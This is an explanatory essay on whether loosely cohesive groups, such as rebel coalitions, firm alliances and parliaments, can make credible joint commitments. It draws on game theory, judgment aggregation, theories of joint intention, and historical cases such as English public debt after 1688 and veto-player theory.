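# Can a loosely cohesive group of actors make credible joint commitments?

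## What makes a promise credible, and what changes when a group makes it?

A credible commitment is a promise or threat that others have good reason to expect its maker to carry out. Economists and political scientists have studied these commitments since the 1950s because loans, ceasefires, price agreements and arms treaties all depend on them. Most have treated the promiser as a single actor with one will and full control over its actions, but real promisers often lack that unity and control. A rebel movement may sign a ceasefire that half its commanders dislike, a trade association may make a pledge for firms that never voted for it, and several AI companies may jointly promise a government that they will test their models before release.

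Here, a group is loosely cohesive if its command is unclear, its members want different things, or its leaders only partly control the people who must comply. Judging whether to believe such a group's promises is hard, so this section starts with the simpler case of one promiser.

### Binding oneself

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956, reprinted as chapter 2 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, 1960), Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a buyer wants to pay $16,000 for a house that he values at $20,000, and the seller knows how much he values it. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, since both know that the buyer would rather pay more than lose the house. But if the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, which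 is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the contract to the seller, who can then either accept $16,000 or not sell to him.

The bet works only if the seller can see it and the buyer cannot escape it. Schelling noticed that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer, threatening otherwise to sell at $16,000 and leave the third party with nothing. Anyone with the power to undo a commitment is therefore a party to the bargain, and a group nearly always includes someone who can reopen the decision.

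A promise is meant to reassure the other side. Schelling explained this using a legal privilege of corporations, the "right" to be sued. Although no firm wants to be sued, one that no court could reach would struggle to borrow money, because the lender would have no way to make it repay. In his account, a bargain needs a promise whenever it leaves one party with an incentive to cheat and the other with no control over the final act.

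A promise can be sincere and still not be credible. Schelling imagined a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner, and a prisoner who would willingly swear never to inform on him. Once free, though, the prisoner would have good reason to go to the police. Both can foresee this, so the release may never happen, even though both want it. Schelling's remedy is for the prisoner to commit a disgraceful act in front of the kidnapper, who can then blackmail him into silence. Economists call the underlying pattern time inconsistency, which means planning to do one thing and then preferring another when the time comes, despite having learned nothing new.

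### The commitment problem

The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, put this difficulty at the centre of a theory of war. Because wars are costly, there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon gives two main reasons why states fail to reach one. The first is that states hide their strength and resolve and have reasons to misrepresent them. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides prefer some bargain to war, but at least one would have an incentive to break it later and the other can foresee that. This problem can arise even when neither side is deceived or unusually greedy, and Fearon assumes here that the states understand each other's motives perfectly.

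Fearon's model of preventive war, illustrated here with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Two states, A and B, divide a prize worth 1 unit every year. Each values next year's unit at 0.9 of this year's, so the whole stream is worth 10. In a war, each side loses 2 units and the winner takes the prize for good. A would win with probability 0.4 today and 0.7 from next year on.

If they fight now, A can expect 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 and B can expect 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. Both would prefer a permanent even split, which would give each of them 5. From next year, however, a war would be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to B, so A could demand nine-tenths of the prize every year and B would accept. Even if A hands over the entire prize this year, B can expect only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. That is less than the 4 B can expect from fighting now, so B attacks at once.

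In general, B attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning now and later, c is B's cost of war, and δ is the weight that the states put on next year. A would dearly like to promise the even split. Its trouble is that nothing will stop it from asking for more once it is strong. B, for its part, attacks out of fear of the peace it would later have to accept, and need not expect A ever to invade.

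Fearon saw this problem partly at work in 1914, when Russia could not have credibly promised that it would hold back in the Balkans once its army had grown. He did not claim that this alone caused the war. He also conceded that international politics always lacks an enforcer, so this lack cannot by itself explain why some bargains fail and others hold. The explanation has to come from things that vary, such as the size of the shift in power relative to the cost of fighting. Powell (2006) argued that disputes over things that seem impossible to divide are really commitment problems too.

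### What repetition can do

A court would solve many of these problems. But *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) points out that something must also commit the state's officials to punish those who break contracts and leave everyone else alone. Myerson's answer, for officials and everyone else, is that people keep promises when breaking them would damage a relationship they value. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to keep it, given what the others will do, without an outside enforcer.

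The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two parties each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. In the version in *Repeated Games*, an online textbook chapter, a party that cheats on a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0, while mutual cooperation gives each party 3 and mutual cheating gives each 1. If they play once, each does better by cheating whatever the other does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. If they play indefinitely, each can adopt permanent retaliation ("grim trigger"), which means cooperating until the other cheats and never cooperating again after that.

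Whether this deters cheating depends on the discount factor, the δ of the war example. It is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round is worth today. At 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 now, and at 0.2 it is worth only 2. A low discount factor may reflect impatience, a high interest rate, or a real chance that the parties will never meet again. Robert Axelrod and William Hamilton use this last interpretation in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981).

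A cheat gains 5 − 3 = 2 once. From the next round on, the cheat loses 3 − 1 = 2 every time, for ever, and that string of losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation is at least as good as cheating when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

So the promise holds if each party values the next round at least half as much as the present one. This condition is easy to meet unless the occasions for keeping a promise are rare. A discount factor of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100% per round, but if a round comes once in ten years, that is only a little over 7% a year.

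The result also depends on some demanding assumptions. One is that cheating is detected quickly. If it goes unnoticed for one extra round, the cheat collects 5 twice before retaliation starts, and the threshold rises from 0.5 to about 0.71. Another is that nobody knows which round will be the last. Both parties will cheat in a known final round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning rules out cooperation in every earlier round. Myerson showed that cooperation can survive a known end, provided that the last round is a different sort of game, in which the best reply to friendliness is friendliness and the best reply to hostility is hostility. The threat to turn hostile is then believable because each party would choose hostility once relations had soured.

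Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, because permanent mutual cheating is also self-enforcing. Which outcome the parties reach depends on what they expect each other to do.

Patience does not help at all when betrayal leaves the victim unable to retaliate. Fearon described two gunslingers who would each prefer mutual peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to kill the other by shooting him in the back. Leskelä raised a related worry in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay on bargaining among advanced AI systems. If each round matters more than the last, a party may keep its word while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later, so a good record is rather weak evidence of what it will do in the round that matters most.

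### Three ways a group can fail

Fearon noted that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would be a more accurate name for his subject, and that he had left the internal politics of states aside. The assumption of a unitary actor has to be dropped when a group makes the promise. Somebody has to make the promise, the promiser has to go on wanting to keep it, and people have to carry it out. These steps are so closely connected in a single person that there is little reason to separate them, but in a group any one of them can fail even when the others succeed.

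Unclear command damages the making of the promise. If the treasurer of a sports club agrees to rent a hall, and the committee replies that he had no authority to do so, the club has arguably not broken a promise, because it never made one. The hall's owner does not know whom to hold to it. Schelling described the opposite case, a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and not a cent more, and whose directors cannot meet again for months. There the line of authority is so plain that it binds. (Whether a group gains credibility from having several veto players, people or bodies whose consent it needs to change a policy, is a further question.)

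Divergent aims make a group less likely to keep wanting to honour its promise. A group can reverse itself without any member changing his mind, because a majority shifts or an office passes to a rival faction. A leader with a discount factor of 0.8 values next year at 0.8 of this year, which is above the threshold of 0.5. But if he has an even chance of losing office before then and cares nothing for what happens afterwards, his effective discount factor is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and he will cheat. His successor may never have wanted the agreement.

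Leaders with only partial control of their group may be unable to carry out a promise they meant and still mean, because some of those who must comply do not. Political scientists call this involuntary defection, which means breaking an agreement because one cannot deliver compliance, not because one chose to. It can happen even when members are very reliable, if there are enough of them. In a group of twenty, each of whom independently complies 99% of the time, the chance that all comply in a given round is about 82%, and the first breach will come on average in the fifth or sixth round.

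More patient leaders don't solve this problem, because the threat of retaliation deters only deliberate breaches. Under permanent retaliation, one member's lapse ends cooperation for good. A milder punishment lets cooperation survive accidents but deters deliberate cheating less well. The course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* put the discount factor required to deter cheating at about 0.62 when retaliation lasts two rounds and about 0.54 when it lasts three, against 0.5 when it is permanent. (The notes use different payoffs, but the gain from cheating equals the loss per round of punishment in both games, so the thresholds carry over.) An outsider dealing with a loose group therefore has to trade forgiveness against deterrence, usually without knowing whether a breach was deliberate. Leaders who cheated on purpose have an incentive to claim that they lost control.

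Weak control over members can also help a group's leaders. Schelling observed that union officials who want $2 an hour, and expect an offer of $1.60, often stir up their members before the talks. If the officials could then no longer persuade the members to accept less, the employer has to take the threat of a strike seriously. Schelling added that an observer can seldom tell whether this tactic is deliberate. But he also listed a union that cannot bind itself to a no-strike pledge among the parties that may be unable to reach a bargain at all. Weak control makes a group's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so, and restraint is what outsiders usually want groups to promise.

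### Promises inside the group and promises to outsiders

A joint commitment is a promise that several actors make together, either to one another or to outsiders. Four flatmates who agree to take turns cleaning the kitchen have made an inward commitment. Each is both promiser and beneficiary, each can see whether the kitchen is clean, and each can retaliate by leaving the dishes unwashed. But this also punishes the flatmates who did their share. Members who distrust one another may therefore prefer a conditional commitment, a promise to act if, and only if, specified others also act. Schelling suggested another remedy for two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. They can split their gifts into many small payments, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment on the other's good faith.

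If the same flatmates tell their neighbour that there will be no music after eleven, they have made an outward commitment, which benefits him and restricts them. He can hear the music through the wall but probably cannot tell who turned it on, so any complaint he makes to the landlord will be against all four. Schelling noted that bargains often have to be based on what people can observe, and one of his examples is an employer who punishes all his employees for one employee's misconduct. A collective sanction like this may lead the quiet flatmates to restrain the noisy one, or it may only annoy them.

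A group's promise to an outsider usually depends on its members' promises to one another. If flatmates promise a neighbour quiet, for example, he gets it only if they hold one another to it. But members can keep their promises to one another without any promise to outsiders, as when firms in a price-fixing ring stick to their agreement and overcharge their customers.

For an outsider to have good reason to believe a group's promise, several things have to be in place:

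1. Someone with recognised authority over the members has made the promise, in terms definite enough for both sides to agree on what would count as a breach.
2. Whoever holds the decision later, including successors and rival factions, will find keeping the promise better than breaking it. In repeated dealings it is their discount factor that has to clear the threshold, and the signatory's may be beside the point.
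3. The members whose conduct matters will comply out of their own interest, or the leaders can make them.
4. Somebody can detect a breach reasonably soon, and has a response that they would really want to carry out and that reaches the people responsible.
5. The outsider can see all this. Schelling thought a commitment that the other party cannot see a needless surrender of flexibility.

Members who make promises to one another need the same things, and each must also expect enough of the others to comply. A failure of authority, will or control is enough to break the promise, so moderate doubts about each combine into a large doubt about the promise. An outsider who gives the group a 0.8 chance on each of the three, and treats them as independent, should put the odds that it will keep its word at about even.

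## Can a group without clear command form one intention and keep it?

A person who makes a sincere promise intends to keep it. A group has no mind apart from its members' minds, so somebody has to combine their views before the group can intend anything. This can go wrong even if every member thinks clearly, and a group that does form an intention may still want something else when the time comes to act.

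### Three consistent members, one inconsistent group

Imagine that a council of three equal commanders runs a rebel movement and the government offers them a ceasefire. They agree that they should sign if and only if the government will honour it and the movement can hold together without fighting. They vote on each question in turn.

| | Will the government honour it? | Will the movement hold together? | Should we sign? |
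|---|---|---|---|
| Commander A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Commander B | Yes | No | No |
| Commander C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each commander's answers are consistent, yet the council concludes by majority that both conditions for signing are true and that it should not sign. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. It grew out of a legal puzzle that Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986, in which judges vote on whether a contract was valid, whether the defendant broke it, and whether he is therefore liable. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions to 1922 and 1952.

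Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting procedure meeting three requirements can guarantee consistent answers to all questions. The procedure must accept any consistent set of views from the members, count the members equally, and settle every question by the same rule, based only on their answers to that question. A group therefore has to give up one of these requirements to guarantee consistency. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit argued that a group can be an agent in its own right if it keeps its judgments consistent.

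One way is the premise-based procedure, in which the group votes on the premises by majority and infers the conclusion (*Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, 2014). The council would then sign, although two of its three commanders think it should not. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the members vote only on whether to sign, and the council refuses. This respects the majority but leaves the council with no collective view of the premises, and so no reason to give the government. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) says this may be enough for a court, but not for groups that need a complete set of judgments. It also notes that the premise-based procedure works only where the questions divide neatly into premises and conclusions, which they often do not.

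Pettit's *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* treats this as a choice between a group being rational and being responsive to its individual members. Neither voting on the premises nor voting on the conclusion is reliably more cautious. In a case that Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes from Kornhauser and Sager, a prisoner should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if the police forced a confession. One judge accepts the first ground, another accepts the second, and the third accepts neither. If the judges vote on the conclusion, the prisoner gets a retrial by two votes to one, but if they vote on the premises, he doesn't, because a majority rejects each ground.

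The members could also go back and talk. Moen, in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, defends a deliberative procedure because it encourages members to share what they know and leads to the outcomes they find most acceptable. This seems the most attractive option for a small group with time to spare, but it means an outsider cannot predict the group's answer, even if he knows every member's opinion.

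The government in the example is at risk if the council signs by the premise-based route, because two commanders then have a standing reason to ask for a direct vote on the ceasefire, and they would win it. The government can rely on the signature only if the council has also settled who may reopen the question and by what procedure, which a group with unclear command has usually not done.

### Patient and impatient members

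Suppose the council does settle it. The group can still be time inconsistent, simply because some of its members are more patient than others.

Take two members with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, in a group that values each option at the average of what it is worth to them. They can have 10 now or 15 next period. Waiting is worth 13.5 to the patient member and 4.5 to the impatient one, an average of 15 × 0.6 = 9, so the group takes the 10. Now put the same choice ten periods away. The earlier reward is worth an average of

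10 × (0.9¹⁰ + 0.3¹⁰)/2 ≈ 1.74

and the later one

15 × (0.9¹¹ + 0.3¹¹)/2 ≈ 2.35.

The group therefore plans to wait. When the tenth period arrives, it faces the original choice again and takes the 10.

The patient member always prefers to wait and the impatient member never does, but how much each has at stake changes over time. Ten periods ahead, either reward is worth less than a ten-thousandth of a unit to the impatient member, so the patient member's preference decides the matter. On the day itself, the impatient member would lose 5.5 by waiting and the patient member would gain only 3.5, so the group no longer prefers to wait. The reversal comes so late that one period earlier the group still prefers waiting, by 6.75 to 6, and would sincerely tell an outsider that it intends to wait.

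The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that if members' discount factors differ at all, every Pareto efficient and non-dictatorial method of combining their preferences, not just averaging, is time inconsistent. A method is Pareto efficient here if the group prefers one plan to another whenever every member does, and dictatorial if it follows one member and ignores the rest.

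*Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv's working paper behind the article, lists the assumptions. All members judge the same stream of benefits, and each discounts the future at a constant rate, so each is consistent alone. A single smooth utility function represents the group's ranking of the possible streams. The result holds only if the benefits are spread over more than two periods and members differ in patience. Members who share a discount factor can form a consistent group even if they disagree about the value of the benefits.

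One might reply that the group should pick one discount factor, perhaps the average, and stick to it. The table adapts one of their examples, in which three plans each pay out over three periods. It shows each plan's value to members with discount factors of 0 (only the first period counts), 0.5, and 1 (all periods count equally).

| Plan | Discount factor 0 | Discount factor 0.5 | Discount factor 1 |
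|---|---|---|---|
| X: 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Y: 11, 4, 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Z: 12, 4, 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

In a group of only the two members at the extremes, both prefer Y to X. But the group would choose X if it applied their average discount factor of 0.5.

If all three belong and they vote, majorities prefer Y to X, Z to Y, and X to Z. So whichever plan the group adopts, two members would rather have one of the others. The result depends on who decides the order of the votes and who can end the voting, and a group without clear command has not assigned those powers.

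### What the experiment tested

In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, Jackson and Yariv (2014) looked for the same pattern in people's choices. Sixty subjects at a Los Angeles laboratory each made 38 decisions as a "social planner", choosing between two sets of payments for a group of three. The experimenters then paid another participant, in a randomly assigned role, according to the planner's choice.

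To control each member's patience, the experimenters assigned discount factors and converted each delayed reward into what it would be worth to a person with that factor, so nobody had to wait for the money. In one choice, two members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the options were 105 each at once or 160 each a period later. The planner saw these as payments of 105 and 105, or of 32 and 144. A third member got 80 either way. Another choice delayed both rewards by one period, which changed the payments to 21 and 95, or 6 and 130. A planner who only wants the largest total takes the earlier reward in the first choice and the later one in the second, as more than a third of the subjects did.

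Across these choices, three quarters of the planners were present-biased, meaning they were less patient about immediate rewards than about distant ones. Only one of the sixty was consistent throughout. About a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also gave some weight to equality. In slides on the project, Jackson and Yariv (2012) report that groups of three also voted on such plans, and that voting cycles appeared in 80 to 100% of the cases where selfish voting would produce them.

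The experiment is weaker evidence about broken plans than these figures suggest. Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, objected that Jackson and Yariv had conflated separate properties. Preferences are stationary if delaying two rewards by the same amount never changes which one looks better today. They are time consistent if a plan that looks best today still looks best when the time comes. They are time invariant if the group ranks its possible futures the same way whatever the date. Any two of these imply the third. The planners violated stationarity, but each decision was a one-off, so none of them ever had to decide whether to stand by an earlier plan. Each planner was also a single person choosing for others, so the main experiment involved no collective decision.

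The objection applies to the theorem too. A group whose members differ in patience cannot have stationary preferences, but it can keep its plans if it gives up time invariance. Millner and Heal showed how a group that uses a weighted average can do this. Each member's weight after t periods must be proportional to his starting weight multiplied by δᵗ, where δ is his own discount factor. In the example above, if the two members started with equal weight, the impatient one would have about 1/59,000 of the total weight by the tenth period, so the group would wait for the 15 as planned.

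Whether this is reasonable depends on the group. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who at sixty inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers fast. Ten years later, a planner with time-invariant preferences would treat the sisters' claims as equal and give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would find that unfair and want the original division to stand. Their second example is a country that extracts oil over many generations. Different people decide each time, and nobody from the first generation is present to insist on the old plan. Millner and Heal think time invariance, and therefore reversal, is the more realistic assumption in that case.

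Time inconsistency is therefore not strictly necessary for groups, though the subtitle of Jackson and Yariv's paper may suggest it is. But avoiding it requires the impatient member to accept almost no influence when he cares most about the decision. A group with a firm constitution might hold him to that. In a loose group, he can demand that everyone reconsider with equal weights, and the group then reverses its decision as before. Changing membership makes this worse, since newcomers never agreed to the original weights.

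### What members owe one another

These models treat a plan as a preference that may or may not last. Many people would say this leaves something out, because members who agree on a plan seem to owe it to each other to carry it out. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert gave the best-known account of this obligation. In *Joint Commitment*, she argues that joint commitment is central to our everyday concepts of agreements, social conventions and acting together.

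On her account, people form a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the others, and all of them know this. They don't have to say "I promise"; if Gina suggests going to the library this afternoon, Harry only has to say "Sure". Because they created the commitment together, neither can cancel it without the other's agreement, whereas a person can cancel a private decision alone.

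The commitment also gives each party some authority over the others. In *Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert considers Marta and José, who are walking together. If José stops, Marta has the standing to demand that he keep walking and to rebuke him if he doesn't. In Gilbert's view, this is equivalent to José having an obligation to Marta, though not necessarily a moral one.

Michael Bratman, her main rival, builds shared intention out of the intentions of individuals. Roughly, two people share an intention to paint a house if each intends that they paint it, each intends that they do so by way of the other's intention and with plans that fit together, and all this is common knowledge between them. They will often have obligations to each other too, but Bratman thinks these come from ordinary morality, for instance from having encouraged someone to rely on you.

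The two accounts differ on whether a shared intention survives when somebody quietly drops out. *Intuitions about Joint Commitment* discusses Gilbert's case of Pam and Ned, who are climbing a hill when Ned changes his mind about going to the top. Gilbert holds that Ned could not cancel their intention by himself, so it still stands. The paper quotes Bratman's reply that the shared intention ended when Ned changed his mind.

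Bratman's account is probably more useful to an outsider who wants to know whether the pair will reach the top. Gilbert may be right that Ned has wronged Pam, but Ned is still going home. Her account permits an even wider gap between what a group intends and what its members will do. *Shared Intention Is Not Joint Commitment*, a critical article, notes that on her view a group can intend something that no member personally intends to bring about, in which case no member would be disposed to act on the group's intention.

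The bond is still some evidence that the members will keep to the plan. People generally dislike a rebuke they know they deserve, and a member who wants to hold the others to the plan can appeal to something they all accepted. But its value to an outsider depends on whether any member will speak up and whether the others will care. The members also owe the obligation only to one another. If the three commanders agree among themselves to observe a ceasefire, they can release one another from it whenever all three wish, without the government's consent. The government gains a right to complain only if the commanders also make the agreement with it, and that right does not by itself give it reason to expect compliance.

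Gilbert's two walkers both plainly agreed to the walk, but a loose group such as a rebel movement may have thousands of fighters who were nowhere near the talks, and it is hard to see how they expressed readiness to commit to anything. Gilbert answers that members can jointly commit themselves to accept some person or body as deciding for them all. That helps only if they have done so and outsiders can tell whom they chose.

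### Who may speak for the group, and for how long

The law often protects outsiders who cannot tell whether a representative has authority to make a commitment. Under the common-law doctrine of apparent authority, a company must generally honour a contract that its agent signed without permission if the company's own conduct led the other side to reasonably believe the agent had permission. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers are likewise presumed to have authority to commit their countries to a treaty. A state cannot escape the treaty on the ground that its representative broke domestic rules, unless the breach was obvious and concerned a rule of fundamental importance.

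These rules work only if a court or an established practice backs them and everyone knows which offices exist. A coalition of militias or an informal alliance of firms meets neither condition. Even in a well-documented organisation, different people can hold formal authority and practical control, as happened when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and he returned within days. An outsider then has to decide whether to deal with the person who has the title or the one the members obey.

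A 1923 arbitration between Britain and Costa Rica dealt with both this problem and a change of leadership. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917 and ruled for about two years, and the next government annulled many of his contracts. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held that Tinoco's regime could bind its successors because it had controlled the country and was therefore its real government, whether or not Britain had recognised it. But he rejected a British-backed claim by the Royal Bank of Canada, which had paid out money when it had every reason to know that Tinoco wanted it for himself and his brother. On this approach, a leader who controls a group can bind it as long as he is acting for the group rather than for himself.

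A promise can formally outlive the leader who made it, because it belongs to the state or company and not to the person. But the new leader still has to want to keep it. He has the most reason to do so if the group still gains from it, or if he needs outsiders to trust his own promises. They have less reason to trust him if he breaks his predecessor's promise, which would show that the group's promises last only as long as the leader who made them. In a group without settled offices, he can more easily avoid this loss of trust by claiming that his predecessor never spoke for the group.

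## Does dividing power make a group's promises stronger or weaker?

A leader who can cancel his predecessor's promises alone can also cancel his own. A group can guard against this by giving several people or bodies a veto, so that nobody can break the group's promises without the others' consent. Many political scientists think that several veto players make a government's promises more credible. But people who negotiate with rebel coalitions or loose alliances usually fear that each extra centre of power could wreck the agreement.

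### English public debt after 1688

The best-known argument for dividing power comes from English public finance. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) described how badly the Stuart kings treated their lenders. In 1617, for example, James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for a year at 10%. When the year ended, he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and made the lenders renew the loan. The Crown then paid nothing for several years, cut the rate to 8% in 1624, and repaid the loan only in 1628.

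A king who expected to borrow again had some reason to treat his lenders well. North and Weingast argued that this reason was too weak, because kings were most tempted to default during expensive wars, when their own survival was in doubt and they cared least about future loans.

In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament replaced James II with William and Mary. After that, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan or raise a tax. Parliament represented people with wealth to protect, who could block a default they opposed. The Crown also lost the power to dismiss judges at will. A king who ignored these limits risked removal, a believable threat after the overthrow of Charles I and James II. William had reason to accept the limits because Parliament gave him enough tax revenue to fight France.

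| | Government debt | Interest on new loans |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | about £1 million | 6–30%, short term only |
| 1697 | £16.7 million | 6.3% |
| 1720–21 | £54 million | 5% |
| 1730–31 | £51.4 million | 3% |

Borrowing soared while interest rates fell, so North and Weingast concluded that lenders had come to see default as much less likely. That seems right, but it is less clear how much of the change the veto explains. The evidence comes from one country before and after one revolution, and the government was still paying 14% on long-term loans in 1693 and early 1694, five years after Parliament gained its new powers. North and Weingast attribute the delay to lenders needing time to learn how the new institutions worked.

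North and Weingast thought Parliament's motives were "no more lofty than those of the Crown", so they also had to explain why Parliament did not default. They pointed to the courts, the variety of interests in Parliament, and the procedure by which only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could grant it. But they added that this was not a clear-cut system of checks and balances, because its designers worried far more about restraining royal power than about protecting the Crown from Parliament.

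David Stasavage later argued in *Public Debt and the Birth of the Democratic State* (2003) that a parliament reassures lenders only while their allies control it. The Whigs had close ties to the government's creditors, whereas the Tories drew support from landowners who disliked paying taxes to service the debt. Stasavage linked the government's borrowing costs to which party held power, and argued that lenders became more confident during the long Whig dominance that began after 1714.

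The slow fall in interest rates fits his account fairly well. The original argument still stands, since it always depended on Parliament representing the wealthy. But his account means that an outsider should now look at whether the person who holds a veto wants the promise kept, because the veto protects the promise only if they do.

### When an extra veto adds nothing

The political scientist George Tsebelis built a general theory on this idea in *Veto Players* (2002). In his theory, a group can change a policy only if every veto player prefers the new policy to the existing one. How hard a policy is to change therefore depends on how far apart the veto players' preferences are, as well as how many veto players there are.

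Suppose two parties must both agree before a government can change its inflation target. One wants inflation of 2%, the other wants 8%, and each prefers rates closer to its own. If the target is 3%, the first party will block any increase and the second will block any cut. The same holds for every target between 2% and 8%. Adding a third party that wants 5% makes no difference, because any move within this range already hurts one of the other two. But if all the parties want 8%, they will raise the target to 8%, however many of them there are.

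This theory explains stability, or how hard policy is to change, which is not quite the same as credibility. If the target had started at 8% and the government had promised to cut it to 2%, the second party's veto would have blocked the cut. In *The limits of delegation* (2003), Philip Keefer and David Stasavage argued that whether several veto players make a promise more credible depends on how uncertain the status quo is, which veto player controls the agenda, and whether the veto players have handed the decision to an independent agency.

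Their main application was to central banks. A government may promise low inflation and then, once workers have agreed their wages, prefer a burst of inflation that temporarily raises employment. The usual remedy for this standard case of time inconsistency is to let an independent central bank decide, but that works only if something stops the government from overruling the bank or dismissing its governor. In the example above, a single ruling party that wants 8% could overrule a bank that aims for 3%, but not if it needs the consent of a party that wants 2%.

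Keefer and Stasavage tested this by comparing how a central bank's legal independence related to inflation in countries with different numbers of veto players. Independence did more to restrain inflation where there were several. Governments in those countries were also less likely to replace central bank governors for political reasons, especially when the veto players' views were far apart. Other differences between the countries, such as how well their courts work, could explain these results, but the finding about governors makes the veto explanation more convincing because political replacement is what vetoes should prevent.

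An earlier article by Keefer and Stasavage (2002), *Checks and Balances, Private Information, and the Credibility of Monetary Commitments*, suggests a limit. It argues that veto players should matter a great deal for central bank independence but not at all for a fixed exchange rate. A likely reason is that a finance minister can often devalue the currency overnight without a vote, so the other veto players can object only after the promise is broken.

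### Tied hands at the bargaining table

The need for consent also affects which promises a group makes. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains both with foreigners and with his own side. The two sides' negotiators reach a provisional agreement, and each must then get it ratified at home. Putnam used the term "win-set" for the set of agreements that a side would ratify.

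Ratification in this sense need not involve a vote. If a government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the unions refuse to cooperate, Putnam would say that ratification has failed. Nor is it peculiar to democracies, since the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. The idea therefore suits loose groups well. Anyone whose cooperation the agreement needs is a ratifier, whether or not the group has given him a formal role. (Failed ratification is what Putnam had in mind when he introduced the term "involuntary defection".)

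A smaller win-set makes agreement less likely but can get a negotiator better terms. Imagine two countries dividing gains worth 100. If the first country's legislature will reject any share below 60, its negotiator can truthfully refuse an even split, and the other side may settle for 40. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after Schelling's argument about negotiators with tied hands. But if the second country's legislature insists on at least 50, no division satisfies both, and they get nothing. In Putnam's example of win-sets that did not overlap, Britain and Argentina negotiated at length over the Falkland Islands, but one capital or the other rejected several tentative agreements before the 1982 war.

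Later models specify when tied hands help:

- **Both sides are constrained.** Tarar (2001), in *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints*, found that a tightly constrained negotiator does better than if neither side were constrained, provided that the other side's constraint is only low or medium.
- **The legislature is too hawkish.** Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff (1997) found that a legislature more hawkish than its negotiator helps him win concessions, but only up to a point. Beyond that, the foreign government would rather have no agreement.
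- **The other side cannot see the constraint.** In Tarar's model, incomplete information can produce the complete opposite of what the conjecture predicts, and delay can leave both sides worse off than if neither were constrained. A negotiator who says that her legislature would never accept an offer may be telling the truth, but she would say the same if it weren't true.
- **Voters are watching.** *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) considers voters who choose leaders by what they expect them to do next. Hawkish negotiators may then reject deals that would benefit both sides, and in extreme cases accept worse deals than doves would.

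Most of these models assume that a ratifier compares the deal with having no deal, so one who would suffer badly without a deal approves anything and gives her negotiator no leverage. Humphreys, in *Strategic Ratification*, objected that she may reject an offer that is better than no deal because she expects a better one. Jongryn Mo had explored a related possibility in 1994, in which domestic players might later make their own proposals. Foreigners gain less from delay if they may later face a domestic player who demands more, so they offer the present negotiator better terms.

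Humphreys illustrated his argument with two negotiators who take turns proposing how to divide a dollar. If both have a discount factor of 0.8, his formula gives the one who receives the first offer about 44 cents. Suppose her side also has a ratifier with a discount factor of 0.95, who will get a tiny fraction of whatever she wins. The first offer has to be good enough that this more patient person won't wait for the next round, so it rises to about 79 cents. If the ratifier gets nothing from the deal, the ratifier has no reason to hold out, and the offer stays at about 44 cents.

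In Humphreys's model, the conjecture holds very widely when failing to reach a deal would hurt everyone. The exceptions arise when the negotiators are very impatient and the prize is hard to divide. In one of his examples, a negotiator who needs to win over the ratifier gives up least by conceding mostly on an issue where the two negotiators had agreed, and both negotiators end up worse off. Internal disagreement therefore helps a group on matters it disputes with the other side, but can hurt it on matters where the negotiators want the same thing.

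The European Union has often succeeded in trade talks with the United States, even though its member states often disagree. Meunier and her co-authors attributed these successes to the bargaining power that the EU's institutions give its negotiators.

This leverage doesn't help an outsider judge whether the group will keep the deal. Ratification gives some reassurance, because a legislature that approved an agreement was presumably willing to abide by it at the time. But in a loose group, people who never approved the agreement may still be able to break it.

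### How many people does it take to break the promise?

Suppose a group has five members, and each independently wants to break the group's promise with probability 0.2. The chance that the group breaks its promise depends on how many members must want to break it.

| Members needed to break the promise | Chance that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Any 1 | 0.67 |
| Any 2 | 0.26 |
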